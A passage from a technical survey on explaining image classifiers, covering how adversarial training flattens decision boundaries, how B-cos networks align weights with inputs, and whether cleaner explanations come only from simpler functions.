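The boundary between two classes is the set of images for which both have the same score. It is flat for an affine classifier. To measure its curvature, the team trained ResNet-50s with ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, because ReLU's kinks would make the curvature infinite. From each of 50 test images, they searched for the nearest boundary in ten perpendicular directions. At the boundary points, they calculated how strongly the boundary bends in every direction.

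Adversarial training flattened the boundaries, both near altered images and between pairs of ordinary test images. The effect was largest in the directions where the boundary is closest and smaller in random directions. The training method affected curvature much more than the architecture did, and a 70-layer network gave largely consistent results.

A network trained this way is much harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images:

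| Length of the alteration | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 79.9% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.4% |

According to the theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues, flatter level sets should make attribution maps more stable, but Paiton and colleagues did not test any maps. A stable map also need not be meaningful. After adversarial training, the classes just across the boundary were more varied and less related in meaning to the image's own class.

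The measurements are of differences between class scores, and a network can have flat boundaries between classes without having linear units inside it. The ResNet-50 that Wang and Ponce studied was also adversarially trained, but its deep units were far from affine.

### Networks that align their weights with the image

B-cos networks do not try to keep the pixel weights constant. Instead, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, designed them so that the weights at each image look like the part of the image that matters. An ordinary unit computes w·x, which equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the weights and the input. A B-cos unit fixes the length of w at 1 and computes

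‖x‖ · |cos θ|ᴮ · sign(cos θ).

For the input (3, 4), which has length 5, the weights (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction and give a response of 5 whatever the value of B. The weights (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6 with the input, so they give 3 when B = 1, as in a linear unit, but only 1.8 when B = 2. A unit can therefore respond strongly only if its weights align closely with its input, and training for high class scores pushes the weights toward this alignment.

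The same formula can be written as |cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹ · w·x, which is a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input. Multiplying these weights through the layers gives one matrix W(x) for each image. Because the layers have no constant terms, the output is exactly W(x)x. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) notes that ReLU networks can be rewritten in a similar way, but that their weights generally lack this alignment with the input.

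The design also discourages units from cancelling distractors. In the stray-light example, a unit subtracts the second pixel from the first. At pixel values of 7 and 5, a linear unit with weights of length 1 would respond with 1.41, but a B-cos unit with B = 2 responds with only 0.23, because its weights are almost at right angles to the image. This should make the explanation easier to read, but it also makes it harder for the network to learn this useful subtraction.

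B-cos versions of common networks lost at most 1.9 points of accuracy on ImageNet:

| Architecture | Ordinary network | B-cos version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| Inception v3 | 77.3% | 75.4% |

Longer training closed the gap for DenseNet-121. The comparison somewhat favors the B-cos networks, because each of their units has two sets of weights and outputs the larger of two B-cos responses. The B-cos networks also took up to 60% longer to train and run.

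Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, convert trained networks into B-cos networks. This takes a fraction of the compute needed to train a B-cos network from scratch and often gives better accuracy. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, extended the B-cos design to ConvNeXt and vision transformers with similar accuracy on ImageNet.

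To test the explanations, Böhle and colleagues arranged photographs of nine classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on that class's photograph. The maps from W(x) scored close to perfect for all four architectures. No other method they tried did as well on either the B-cos networks or the ordinary ones. This test has the same limits as the earlier grid tests.

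The evidence is weaker for intermediate units, although W(x) gives an exact account of every unit in every layer. Böhle and colleagues displayed the weights of units in the 87th layer of a DenseNet-121 and found some that responded to wheels, faces or eyes in many sizes and poses. Others responded to watermarks, which an auditor would want to know. The team checked 100 images for each of five units by eye, without a score or a comparison with other methods. *COMIX* (2025) builds on the same idea to explain the features that an image activates, as well as the class.

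An exact summary of a response also doesn't necessarily predict how the response will change. For the unit with weights (1, 0) and B = 2, the input (3, 4) gives W(x) = (0.6, 0), so the second component of the input seems irrelevant. But raising it from 4 to 4.1 lowers the response from 1.80 to 1.77, because the input then points further away from the weights. W(x) treats the alignment as fixed, but changing the image usually changes the alignment too.

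### Whether the explanation improves because the function is simpler

A network may be easier to explain only because it computes something simpler. For example, when Chu and colleagues classified images of coats and pullovers, a linear classifier reached 83.9% accuracy, and its pixel weights clearly highlighted collars and shoulders. A small ReLU network reached 86.8%, but its weights were cluttered.

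However, when they trained the network with a constraint that favours few, non-negative weights, the weights became much cleaner and accuracy was still 86.7%. For boots and bags, the same constraint reduced the number of regions containing training images from 78 to 3, while accuracy stayed at 99.9%. The constrained function was simpler in that case, but the lost complexity had not measurably improved accuracy. Ben Dror and colleagues found something similar in much larger networks, which could lose most of their nonlinear layers before accuracy dropped sharply.

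B-cos networks are a clearer counterexample, because their explanations improve as their layers become less linear. Böhle and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with different values of B, where a higher B makes the layers more nonlinear. At B = 1, where the network is piecewise linear like a ReLU network, accuracy was 93.5%. At B = 2.5, accuracy was 92.4%, and the maps located the right photograph much better. Greater linearity therefore cannot be the reason for the better maps.

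The objection is stronger for adversarial training, which raised the error on ordinary images from 4.8% to 9.2%. The network has probably stopped using some faint patterns that help classify ordinary images but are easy for an attacker to change. An explanation that omits them would be correct for this network but wrong for the more accurate one.

An auditor explaining a network already in use can't retrain it and present the new network's explanations as those of the old one. Soft pullbacks and splitting avoid this problem because they leave every prediction unchanged, but they have been tested only on class scores. A fair test for intermediate units would compare ordinary and B-cos networks of equal accuracy by asking people to predict, from the explanations, how a unit will respond to new photographs.
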